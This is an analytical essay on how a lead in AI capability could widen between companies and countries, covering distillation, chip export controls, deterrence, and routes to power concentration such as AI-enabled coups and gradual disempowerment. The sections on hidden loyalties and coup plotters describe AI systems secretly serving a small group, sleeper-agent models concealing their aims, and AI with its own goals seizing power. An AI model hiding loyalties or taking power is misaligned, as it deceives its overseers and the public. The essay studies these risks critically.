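Suppose a Chinese company releases a model that matches an American one four months after the American model's release. If the American company had its model internally for three months before releasing it, and the Chinese company held its own for only two weeks, the true lead is six and a half months. The forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* gives a real example. Kimi K2.6 came out two months after Claude Opus 4.6 and scored slightly higher on one index. But Anthropic already had Mythos internally in February, so the post estimates the true gap at about six months.

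If American companies stopped releasing their best models, the gap between publicly available American and Chinese models would close as Chinese models caught up with the last American releases. The gap between the two countries' best models, including unreleased ones, could still be growing. Governments that rely on public scores would then wrongly conclude that the American lead had disappeared when it mattered most.

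### What is a four-month lead worth?

If a follower stays a fixed number of months behind, the gap in capability depends on the leader's pace:

gap = lead × leader's pace

A four-month lead equals eight months of progress at the old pace if the leader moves twice as fast, and 40 months if it moves ten times as fast. For comparison, GPT-4 came out in March 2023, 40 months before Kimi K3.

The gap would take time to grow this large. Suppose the leader automates its research and becomes ten times as fast. In the four months the follower needs to reach the same point, the leader makes 40 months' worth of progress. If the follower then also becomes ten times as fast, the gap stops growing but doesn't shrink. It closes only if the leader slows down, for instance because it is running out of improvements to find.

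In Cotra's *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), the main reason to expect a single company to become extremely powerful is that fast progress could widen a small lead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for about two years, but Cotra thinks there is a good chance that whichever is slightly ahead when AI matches human researchers will soon have AI vastly more powerful than its competitors'.

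The outcome depends heavily on what the followers do. The table shows the gap one year after the leader speeds up, for a follower that starts four months behind. The gap is measured in months of progress at the old pace.

| What the follower does | Leader twice as fast | Leader ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at the old pace | 16 | 112 |
| Speeds up as much as the leader on reaching the same capability | 8 | 40 |
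| Copies every improvement after two months | 4 | 20 |
| Steals the leader's model after six months, then continues at the old pace | 6 | 54 |
| Steals the model after six months and has as many chips as the leader | 0 | 0 |

Copying keeps the gap small only if copying also gets faster. If the leader progresses ten times as fast, a follower must cut its delay from four months to about 12 days to keep the gap at its present size. That is hardly possible if every improvement requires training a new model.

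Training time also limits the leader. In August, Lifland and colleagues changed their forecasting model so that a company must train a new AI model before it benefits from better software, which made very fast progress less likely in the forecast. But a leader that needs two months per training run can still finish two runs during a four-month lead.

In the last row, theft closes the gap completely because the stolen model contains everything the leader's research has achieved up to that point. But the follower needs chips to use the model. With a fifth of the leader's chips, it can run only a fifth as many copies and a fifth as many experiments. Under the square-root formula that Cotra uses elsewhere, the follower's software then improves a fifth as fast, so the gap immediately reopens.

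### Can followers keep copying?

Followers benefit from the rapid fall in the price of AI. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes this as faster than for any other transformative technology. At that rate, a result that costs $1 today would cost about 43 cents in four months. Cheaper AI spreads the use of existing capabilities, but it doesn't give followers capabilities that only the leader has.

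Slightly older capabilities are enough for many customers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Chinese open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that brought Anthropic its revenue. A company could therefore extend its research lead and still have to cut its prices.

Open weights also let other developers build on a model. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen and argues that wide use leads to improvements that attract more users.

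Companies with fewer chips can also use them more efficiently. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer that nearly matched OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training computation. In January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5's release, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored within 2 points of it with roughly an eleventh of the estimated training computation.

Part of this efficiency comes from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. In *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, a 2026 investigation carried by AsiaOne, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from universities into industry. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 training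 examples in two languages for a Qwen model.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrower gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. Forecasts of the gap depend partly on how much distillation has helped, because it works only while followers can use the leader's models. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation would leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

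American companies are already making distillation harder. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to a person quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Keeping a model internal is the most effective safeguard, since followers then have no answers to copy. But the leader also gives up revenue that it may need to buy chips.

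Researchers who change jobs take ideas with them, and California, where several leading AI companies are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Companies publish little about their best training methods, so job changes may be one of the quickest ways for those methods to spread. They would matter less if AI systems did most of the research and fewer people understood the results.

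Copying may therefore work less well once research is automated than it does now. Followers would also have AI to help them rediscover the leader's methods, but they would still need chips to test those methods.

### Chip export controls

The United States is trying to preserve its advantage in computing power. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule to close a loophole that let Chinese companies use advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The rule restricts sales to data centres in more than 20 countries under US arms embargoes, including China. It also requires new licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that chips will be diverted (*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson, 2026). The commerce secretary has wide discretion over which buyers need more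 safeguards (*U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, Wang, 2026).

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the interval could grow to a year or more if the company lost all access to computing power abroad. With a one-year interval, Moonshot's best model would be three months older on average, even if each new model came as close to the frontier as before. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 could slip into 2027. These are warnings from a few anonymous sources within days of the rule taking effect, not measurements of its effects.

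Some chips get past the export controls, too. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that smugglers brought $3 billion worth into China through Malaysia. The controls may also push Chinese companies to become more efficient and to buy Chinese chips. Z.ai says a new design lets its GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), match models about three times as large.

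The effect of export controls depends on when the milestones arrive. A rule made in November 2026 doesn't remove chips that Chinese companies already have, so it can do little about a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) that arrives in early 2027. It could matter a great deal over the following years. If American computing power grew 2.5-fold a year while China's stood still, a ratio of 5 to 1 would become 12.5 to 1 after one year and 31 to 1 after two. If the milestones take until the late 2030s, China has much more time to build its own chip industry.

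John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' China committee, said the Commerce Department rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race" (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The China scholar Samm Sacks called the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile" (Chan and Castillo, *As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026). A country that depends on a narrow lead has a strong incentive to go faster, which makes it harder for either side to slow down for safety.

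### Would a lead bring military dominance?

A lead of a few months would matter most if it let the leader gain an advantage that the follower couldn't undo. Cotra expects armed forces to eventually depend on AI for defence against other countries' AI. If one developer's AI were far ahead, everyone else's defences might fail. Cotra also thinks a company with exclusive access to a vast superintelligent workforce could plausibly develop weapons quickly that threatened even the US military.

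Sceptics reply that even if an army quickly adopted a new weapon, factories would still have to build it in large numbers, and they can't speed up tenfold just because research does. New weapons have also seldom decided wars by themselves. Britain introduced the tank in 1916, but Germany defeated France and Britain in 1940 with fewer tanks, largely because it used them better. Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but this did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading West Berlin.

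Opponents can also prepare countermeasures, and nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle for a would-be dominant power. Several countries keep nuclear missiles on submarines so that they can retaliate after a surprise attack. If AI gave an attacker an independent 95% chance of finding each of ten submarines, the attacker would still have about a 40% chance of missing at least one. Even if the chance of finding each submarine were 99%, that risk would be about 10%, and a single submarine can destroy many cities. AI could also help the defender hide its submarines better.

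The sceptics' case is weaker for cyberattacks, which don't require factories. An attacker could disrupt communications or weapons systems without finding every submarine. The historical examples also involve one new weapon at a time, whereas AI research could improve many technologies at once. A four-month lead therefore looks too short for conventional military dominance, but possibly long enough for serious sabotage.

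### Sabotage and deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that if one state sought dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage its AI projects before it succeeded. Their methods could range from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres. Because each side knows this, neither should dare to try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

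For this deterrence to work, a state has to notice a rival's attempt, be able to stop it and convince the rival that it would. Fast progress makes all of this harder. If automating AI research makes progress ten times faster and the state takes three months to notice, its rival will by then have made as much progress as it used to make in 30 months. A company can automate research inside data centres it already owns, so satellite images might show nothing unusual. The rival can also keep copies of its model in several places, and its AI may help to defend them.

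States also have no obvious point at which to act. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack, which is usually unmistakable, but AI progress is gradual. A state that waits for proof may act too late, but acting on suspicion could start a war between nuclear powers over a false alarm. An open strike on American or Chinese territory would be so dangerous that the threat is hard to believe. Covert sabotage is a more credible threat, but it might only delay the project.

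This makes forecasts a source of risk. A leader who trusts the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast that a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 may think only months are left to act. One who shares Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation would expect more time to negotiate. A government that believes the early forecast might attack even if the forecast is wrong.

### Countries without a leading developer

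No European company is close to the frontier. Medium 3, from the French company Mistral, scored about 135 on the ECI in May 2025, 12 points below OpenAI's o3, released a month earlier. Epoch AI's 2025 study of supercomputers found that Germany, Britain and Japan had marginal shares of AI computing power.

These countries can buy access to American models or run Chinese open-weight ones on their own hardware. Once they have downloaded an open-weight model, no supplier can cut off their access to it. At today's pace, relying on open-weight models means using AI a few months behind the best. If the leaders moved ten times as fast and open-weight developers stayed four months behind, those models would lag by what is now 40 months of progress. That might be good enough for running a hospital but not for defending its computers against an attacker with the newest AI.

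A country without its own AI developer may have little influence over who gets access to closed models or advanced chips, even if it is rich. OpenAI chose who could test Astra's strongest cybersecurity capabilities, and the November rule allows the US government to decide which data centres in Singapore or Brazil can buy advanced chips.

Europe has one important source of leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands can affect how many chips the world makes in future. But withholding new machines would do little about the chips already in American data centres. This leverage would matter in a contest lasting a decade, but much less if a company's existing chips could decide the outcome within months.

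## How could fast progress put power within a country in few hands?

Countries without their own AI developer have little leverage over those that have one, and citizens could end up with similarly little leverage over their own government and employers. Rulers and owners have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that could do their jobs would weaken that check. A company leader would probably need fast progress and a large lead to seize power, but a head of government might need neither. Citizens could also lose their influence slowly, without anybody planning it.

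### Why rulers need other people

Coup attempts in Germany in 1920 and the Soviet Union in 1991 failed largely because the plotters could not get the help they needed. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor, but civil servants ignored his orders, workers went on strike across the country, and Kapp gave up after four days. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev, but the units they were counting on did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

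A coup's chance of success depends heavily on how many people must cooperate. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders, and each has a 90% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 cooperate is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If autonomous weapons replace 15 of them, the chance rises to 0.9^5, or about 59%. Real officers watch each other and prefer to join the winning side, so their decisions are not independent. Even so, a plot that needs fewer people has fewer who can refuse or expose it.

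In their 2025 report *AI-enabled coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. By advanced AI, they mean AI that surpasses top human experts in the fields that matter most for seizing power, such as strategic planning, cyberattacks and weapons development. They think leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try. The report describes three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

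### AI workforces loyal to one leader

Even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, each with a conscience, a family and a career to protect. AI systems could instead be built to obey a single person. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about armed forces, where robots and drones might fully replace soldiers. They expect armies to be cautious, but think competition with other countries could lead them to deploy such weapons without adequate safeguards. A powerful head of state could also press for military AI to put the leader's commands above the law.

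Even without autonomous weapons, a leader could gain a great deal of power from loyal AI in ministries, which would make it easier to watch opponents, censor the press and spread propaganda. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein argues that AI removes the human limitations that still constrained earlier US presidents who expanded their powers. A president can issue an order in minutes, but thousands of people may have to interpret it and carry it out, and some will object or take their time. Rozenshtein's claim is too strong for now, because governments would first have to hand this work to AI.

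After a coup, AI workers could also keep the economy and the ministries running during a strike. The new ruler could even replace the coup's supporters with AI soon after taking power, which should make people more reluctant to help a would-be dictator.

### Hidden loyalties

Everybody may know whom a loyal AI workforce obeys. A system with a hidden loyalty would instead appear to serve the law and the public while secretly advancing a small group's interests, as a spy does. Unlike a lone spy, millions of copies of an AI model could share the same hidden loyalty, because they can all come from the same few training runs.

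Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar see leaders inside AI projects as the people most likely to make AI systems secretly loyal to themselves, especially once AI has replaced their research staff and no employee is in a position to notice. If those systems also designed their own successors, each generation could pass the loyalty on to the next, until governments and armies depended on AI that was secretly loyal to someone else.

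As evidence, the report cites "sleeper agents", language models that researchers trained to hide their aims until they could act on them. Those experiments show that a model can conceal a behaviour, but not that a hidden loyalty would survive several generations of models or go undetected in the tests an army runs before trusting a system with weapons. The report accepts that testing before military use will be careful, but expects it to be difficult if the AI project is far more advanced than its inspectors.

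Hackers could also misuse such systems. In the online discussion of the report, one reader feared them as much as company leaders, because many more people might be able to break into a company than will ever run one.

### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

A leader with sole access to the best AI would have better advice than anybody trying to stop them. The AI could help plan a political strategy, write propaganda or find weak points in a constitution, which would be useful for dismantling democracy step by step as well as for a coup. Sole access would also make the other two risk factors worse. A head of state could ask the AI which systems to deploy to stay in power, and a company leader could hide a loyalty that nobody else's AI could find.

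Access is already limited because only a few organisations develop frontier AI and few people run them. It could narrow further if costs rise or a government merges the country's AI projects. Executives could also restrict access within a company for security or productivity reasons. There can be good reasons to restrict access. Anthropic and OpenAI employees are debating whether to keep dangerous models internal, which could prevent the public from misusing them but would also give a few people sole use of the strongest systems.

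The report ends its summary with a story that combines the three risk factors. In 2030 the US government merges frontier AI development into one project. Its director gradually replaces the researchers with AI that answers only to him, then has that AI build a hidden loyalty into every later system. The armed forces adopt those systems, and when the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, the director uses the systems to take power.

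This scenario requires the government to give one person very broad authority, the inspectors to fall too far behind to detect the loyalty, and the army to rely on the project's AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider the danger significant if one project is far more capable than its competitors or if armies deploy fully autonomous systems. A very fast rise in capabilities could create such a lead, but an army could automate itself without one, for example over twenty years.

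### A 23% chance of control by fewer than 25 people

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post for the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, gives the most detailed public estimate of this kind of risk. It estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend.

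Most of the risk involves a head of government. In the two largest routes, either an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or a democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company. Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total risk. They are less likely mainly because the company's government can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

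These figures are mostly judgement, and their ranges are wide. According to nonplus, they are a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Splitting a question into parts can make the reasoning easier to criticise, but it can't supply missing evidence. Small differences in the inputs can also have large effects. Suppose a would-be ruler has to overcome four obstacles, with a 50% chance of overcoming each one reached. The chance of success is 0.5^4, or about 6%. If each chance is 60% instead, the chance of success is about 13%, and few people could say which input was right.

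The two assumptions matter as well. Suppose somebody accepts the 23% figure, gives superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving this century, and thinks the alignment problem then has a 50% chance of being solved. The chance that all of this happens and a tiny group takes control is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23 = 0.09

A small group might also take control with AI that is only partly aligned, so the total risk could be higher than 9%.

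We also can't tell from the 23% how much speed matters, because "this century" covers superintelligence whether it arrives in 2028 or 2095. Suppose half of these futures have fast progress and half have slow progress. The average risk would be 23% if the risk were 23% in both halves, but also if it were 35% in the fast futures and 11% in the slow ones. The second case would give a much stronger reason to slow AI down.

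A limit of 25 people is also very strict. The few dozen magnates and officials in Astral Codex Ten's forecast might exceed it. A coup in one country would not necessarily count either, since the winners would also have to gain control over everyone else's future. The probability on this measure can therefore be low even if the probability that democracy ends in a particular country is higher.

### How citizens could lose influence without a coup

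Citizens can lose power without anyone plotting against them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control over the economy, the state and culture through a long series of ordinary decisions to use AI. This could happen without an AI system rebelling or a sudden jump in capabilities.

The argument starts with two reasons that economies and states serve people. People control them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. People also have leverage because economies and states need their work, which is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

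In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, people in rich countries can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas all earn money by helping to supply it. The customers can pay because somebody needs their work too. In the United States, consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. If AI did most of the work, most of that pay would no longer go to workers, and producers would have less reason to supply what workers want.

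Several pressures push companies in this direction:

- A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that lets AI make the decisions.
- A trained AI system can be copied for the price of the computing power, whereas each human expert needs years of education.
- Employers of people have to follow rules on wages, safety and social security, but few equivalent rules apply to AI.
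- People and firms stop investing in skills that they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more likely.

The last of these could start before the AI exists, because it depends only on what people expect. An early forecast could therefore weaken workers' position if people believe it, even if it turns out to be wrong.

AI could make governments depend less on workers, partly by reducing the share of tax revenue that comes from wages. Suppose a country has an output of 100, of which wages make up 60, and taxes all income at 30%. The government collects 30, and 18 of that, or 60%, comes from wages. Now suppose AI raises output to 1,000 while the share of wages falls to 10%. Workers earn 100 in total, two-thirds more than before, but taxes on their wages now supply only 30 of the government's 300 in revenue, or 10%.

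In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, the economy appears to thrive and people may live well on investments or state payments, but a growing share of what the economy produces is unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Each part of society could weaken the others. For example, voters might try to protect jobs by law, but companies that profit from AI could spend some of their profits on lobbying and changing public opinion. This makes the process harder to stop than a decline in wages alone. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

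Power that citizens lose in this way doesn't have to end up with a few people. The owners of AI companies and senior officials would probably hold it for a time. But if AI did the work too quickly and on too large a scale for anybody to supervise, the owners might have only formal control. If nobody were really in control, the outcome would not count towards the 23% estimate, even though citizens would be just as powerless.

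A small group of owners could gain power without keeping their AI secret. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* describes a developer that makes its AI widely available but captures almost all of the economic benefit. That company could dominate the economy even if everybody could use the same AI as its own staff.

### Does competition really force people out?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one for assuming uninterrupted AI progress. It also asks what mechanism would drive such a scenario.

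Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition could put power in few hands. This is convincing for companies in the same market, because a firm that keeps expensive human staff may go bankrupt within a few years if its rivals do the same work for a tenth of the cost. It is less convincing for states. A rich democracy could tax AI profits, share out the money and keep holding elections for a long time, even if a less democratic country grew faster.

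Oil-rich states offer a partial comparison. Several governments get most of their revenue from oil and have little need to tax their people, and many of them are autocratic. But Norway was a democracy long before it found large oil fields in 1969, and it remains one. So a government that no longer depends on taxing wages will not necessarily stop serving its citizens, particularly if its institutions were already strong. However, Norway still needs people to run its ministries and guard its borders, so its experience can't show what would happen in a state that didn't need people for any of its work.

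### Which mechanisms depend on speed?

The table covers the routes described so far. Its answers are based on argument because no country has yet run its ministries or army with AI.

| Mechanism | Does it need fast progress? | Does it need a large lead? | What must AI be able to do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company leader seizes power | Probably, or others have time to respond | Yes, over rivals and the state | Far outperform experts at strategy, cyberattacks and weapons design |
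| Hidden loyalties spread into the government or army | No, but it leaves less time for testing | Probably, over the inspectors | Do nearly all AI research, and be in wide use by the state |
| A head of government replaces officials and soldiers | No, but it helps where terms of office are short | No | Do the work of officials and soldiers |
| A head of government teams up with an AI company | No, but it helps | Yes, over the AI that opponents can use | Give much better advice than opponents have |
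| An autocracy overtakes the democracies | No | Yes, over other countries | Give a country a decisive advantage |
| One company captures most of the income from AI | No | Yes, or some other hold over customers | Do a large share of paid work |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | No | Do most jobs better or more cheaply than people |

In the ECPS interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson put the chance of an intelligence explosion within five years at around 50%. If it doesn't happen, the danger from a company leader falls sharply, because rivals would stay close and governments would have years to act. The danger from a head of government falls less, and gradual disempowerment could still happen in much the same way.

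Fast progress still makes several of these routes easier, partly because elected leaders have limited time in office. An American president can win only two four-year terms. If replacing officials with loyal AI took twelve years, even a president who started on the first day would need a successor to finish it, and the successor might not want to. If it took two years, one president could do it between elections. Autocrats rarely face such a limit, so they can wait for the technology.

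Fast AI progress can also make a coup harder. If AI research took off in 2027, the world's armies would still consist mainly of people and use equipment that needs human crews. A would-be ruler with excellent advice from AI might still find no soldiers willing to obey. Slow progress would give armies decades to replace their troops with machines, and by then there might be no soldiers left who could refuse to take part in a coup. More time reduces the risk only if governments use it to decide whom military AI should obey.

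### Can governments stop AI companies?

Unlike a government, an AI company has no police, courts or soldiers. It also depends on a few suppliers that officials could order to stop serving it. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Nvidia chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of global computing capacity for AI.

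According to Cotra, this protection could fail if the police and the army need AI for defence and one company's AI is far ahead. They would then have to rely on that company's AI even for protection against the company itself, and the government could hardly shut the company down. If the AI were loyal to the company's chief executive, Cotra writes, it would be as if foreign double agents ran the whole government.

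A company leader could not gain power this way until the state had widely adopted the company's systems. Governments usually take years to do that, so they are well placed to stop such a leader in the near future. They will be less able to do so if they come to depend on a single supplier.

A government may also stop a company by taking it over. A commenter on Cotra's article thinks full or partial nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and that the executive branch would then decide what values frontier AI has and when to release it. That would protect the country from the company's chief executive, but it would give the same systems to the head of government, who already commands the army. This is one reason to take the split in the *Paths* estimates seriously, even though the exact numbers are guesses.

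Warnings about coups could make this worse. One reader of the coup report pointed out that cynical leaders might respond by appointing allies to supervise AI companies, so that any coup would at least come from their own side. Another participant in the discussion agreed that people who fear their opponents will seize power may start to want more of it themselves.

### Would rivals catch up?

Exclusive access ends when somebody else builds AI that is just as good. The leading American companies are months apart, so a court or an opposition party that doesn't trust one company's AI can currently buy from another. This competition is a good safeguard if progress is gradual, but an unreliable one in an intelligence explosion, which could turn a short lead into a large gap in capability.

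Keeping several companies close in capability could reduce the risk of a human dictator but raise the risk that AI itself takes control, because, as Cotra notes, companies in a tight race have less time to make their AI safe.

Competition between AI companies would do little to stop a head of government from concentrating power. A president who controls the ministries needs only AI that is good enough to run them. Equally good AI from other companies would matter only if judges, legislators and journalists used it to uncover what the president was doing.

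### Does a coup need soldiers and weapons?

Even with a clever plan, a group would need people or robots to occupy a television station or arrest members of parliament, and robots take time to build. A company that bought weapons on a large scale would also attract attention.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that the plotters might need only a small force. A few battalions have been enough for some past coups, if they could keep other troops from intervening. If the state's army already used autonomous systems, whoever controlled those systems would not need to build any. They also consider secret weapons programmes run by AI, with no human workers to raise the alarm. Such programmes are less plausible in the short term, because factories need materials, electricity and machines that outsiders can see.

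Kapp's troops held Berlin, but he could not govern Germany without officials and workers willing to run it for him. AI could make up for a lack of officials and workers sooner than it could provide an army, since office work needs no new machinery. The need for physical force is therefore a better protection against a company leader than against a president or a general who already commands troops.

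### Would courts and armies resist?

Judges can declare an order illegal, but they can't enforce that decision themselves. Their rulings work because officials, police officers and troops usually obey them. If AI systems did those jobs, the effect of a ruling would depend on what the systems were built to do. Systems that put the president first would carry out every presidential order, including those a court had declared illegal. Several proposed safeguards therefore aim for systems that put the law above their users, since these could refuse illegal orders more consistently than people do.

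Armies raise the same problem. In Moscow, the people who would have had to fire on a crowd stopped the plotters by refusing. An army that keeps people in charge of its weapons keeps this protection, even if AI does its planning and logistics. How soon the protection disappears depends much more on decisions about military equipment than on the pace of AI research.

### Could the plotters trust their AI?

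A coup leader who relies on AI instead of people needs the AI to be loyal. A participant discussing the coup report pointed out that such a leader could not easily use people to control the AI, because most people would oppose the coup. An AI with aims of its own might then help seize power and keep it instead of handing it to the leader.

This risk should deter a careful plotter, though perhaps not an overconfident or desperate one. It also explains why the *Paths* estimates depend so much on the assumption that alignment is solved. Reliable AI would remove the danger of AI systems seizing power for themselves, but would also make them safer for a human to use in a coup.

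### Could AI strengthen citizens instead?

Citizens will have AI too. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes a good scenario in which people use AI agents to check whether the evidence supports a politician's statement and whether the politician used to say something different. Such checks now take time and expertise. If they became quick and easy, politicians would have less to gain from bad arguments. In Page's bad scenario, the state uses AI to watch its citizens, as in George Orwell's *1984*.

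Anybody can check a speech with a model they can buy or download, even one that is some months old, but watching a whole population requires access to cameras, phones and official records, which governments can obtain and citizens can't. Better information also helps people only while they can act on it, by voting, suing or going on strike.

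## How do companies and governments use the forecasts?

Companies and governments use AI forecasts mainly to plan for several possible futures, brief officials, set thresholds for safety measures, and argue for slower development. Very little of this is binding, and much of it deals with how fast AI will improve rather than who will control it. Citizens, courts and legislatures need some idea of when power might shift, because they have the most influence before it does.

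### Scenario planning

A scenario planner writes several possible futures and checks which policies would work in more than one of them. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, contains five such futures for policymakers.

CFG started from two questions. One is whether automated research quickly produces fully autonomous, general-purpose agents, or whether progress levels off and leaves narrower systems. The other is whether one actor dominates AI development or several compete. CFG combined these questions with other factors to arrive at five scenarios, each with two endings.

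Each scenario comes with a list of assumptions. Those for "Plateau" are that high-quality training data runs out, agents struggle with long tasks, companies take years to adopt AI and investors lose interest. One of its two endings is mild, and most people have time to adapt. In the other, a research collective strips the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model in December 2027. The United States, the EU and China ban publication of the largest models in 2028, but only after a wave of cyberattacks.

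In "Big AI", agents transform whole industries but still need human oversight, and a few companies with enough computing power dominate. In one ending, even governments can no longer challenge them. CFG treats control as a separate question from speed, so its readers have to consider that power could become concentrated without an intelligence explosion. The "Plateau" scenario, in which progress levels off by late 2026, is already outdated.

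The appliedAI Institute, a German research organisation, assigns probabilities to three projections of AI progress over the next 36 months. *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), which the institute's experts last reviewed in August, gives a 5% chance that progress reaches a plateau, a 50% chance that it continues at its recent pace and a 45% chance that it accelerates. The projections differ only in how fast capabilities improve, and the institute treats adoption and policy as consequences of that speed.

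It then sorts 33 measures for Europe by the projections in which they would be worthwhile:

- Twenty are worth doing in any case, such as monitoring AI capabilities and studying which jobs AI could affect.
- Eight are worth doing unless progress stalls, such as expanding European computing capacity.
- Five are only for accelerating progress, such as emergency tax measures and ways to intervene quickly after a jump in capabilities.

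Most of the list therefore doesn't depend on which forecaster is right. But the scheme doesn't cover a deliberate slowdown. If governments agreed to hold AI back, capabilities might follow the plateau projection while the chips and methods for much faster progress still existed. The institute's measures also address power mainly in terms of European dependence on foreign suppliers, and none of them covers who inside a government or company may command its AI systems.

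In 2023 the British Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030, built from different answers to five questions: how capable AI is, who owns it and has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published four scenarios in 2026, in which AI progress up to 2030 stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Because the OECD scenarios vary only the pace of progress, they cannot, unlike the British ones, compare cases where different groups control the same technology.

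### Evidence reports for governments

The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026, was chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and had over 100 expert contributors. It describes three plausible paths for AI progress up to 2030. Progress could slow or level off, continue at recent rates, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. The report does not state how likely each path is.

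Calling each path plausible lets experts with very different views sign the same report, but it hides how much they disagree. The appliedAI Institute also considers a plateau possible, but gives it only a 5% chance. A minister who reads only that three paths are plausible might reasonably give each a one-in-three chance, and would then prepare for a plateau that the institute thinks very unlikely.

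An annual report also goes out of date quickly. If ministers use each edition until the next one appears, the report they consult is on average six months old. The February edition came out before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Bengio's team has published shorter updates between editions for this reason.

The first edition, from January 2025, had a section on market concentration. The second has a narrower scope, and its chapters on society-wide risks cover labour markets and human autonomy. The report is meant to inform governments but doesn't make policy recommendations.

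### Anthropic's threshold

A capability threshold is a level of AI capability at which a company has committed in advance to take certain measures. Anthropic sets its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold for automated research can be met in two ways. One is for a single model to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which is close to the definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

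The other is that capabilities improve as much in one year as they otherwise would in two. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of this doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that the doubling refers to overall AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. If it referred to productivity, the fourfold gain that staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview would already have met the threshold.

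Anthropic's position changed within weeks as it prepared to sell shares to the public. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened once. On 9 November it said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it was uncertain about this. The next day, Zinner reports, it announced that it had met the threshold, citing its general pace of improvement and the models it expected to build.

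These statements are compatible because the policy covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects, so a forecast alone can trigger the threshold. This helps because the research behind a faster benchmark trend is finished before the trend becomes visible. But outsiders can't check the forecast. Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when, and it removed its forecasts from the public version of METR's assessment.

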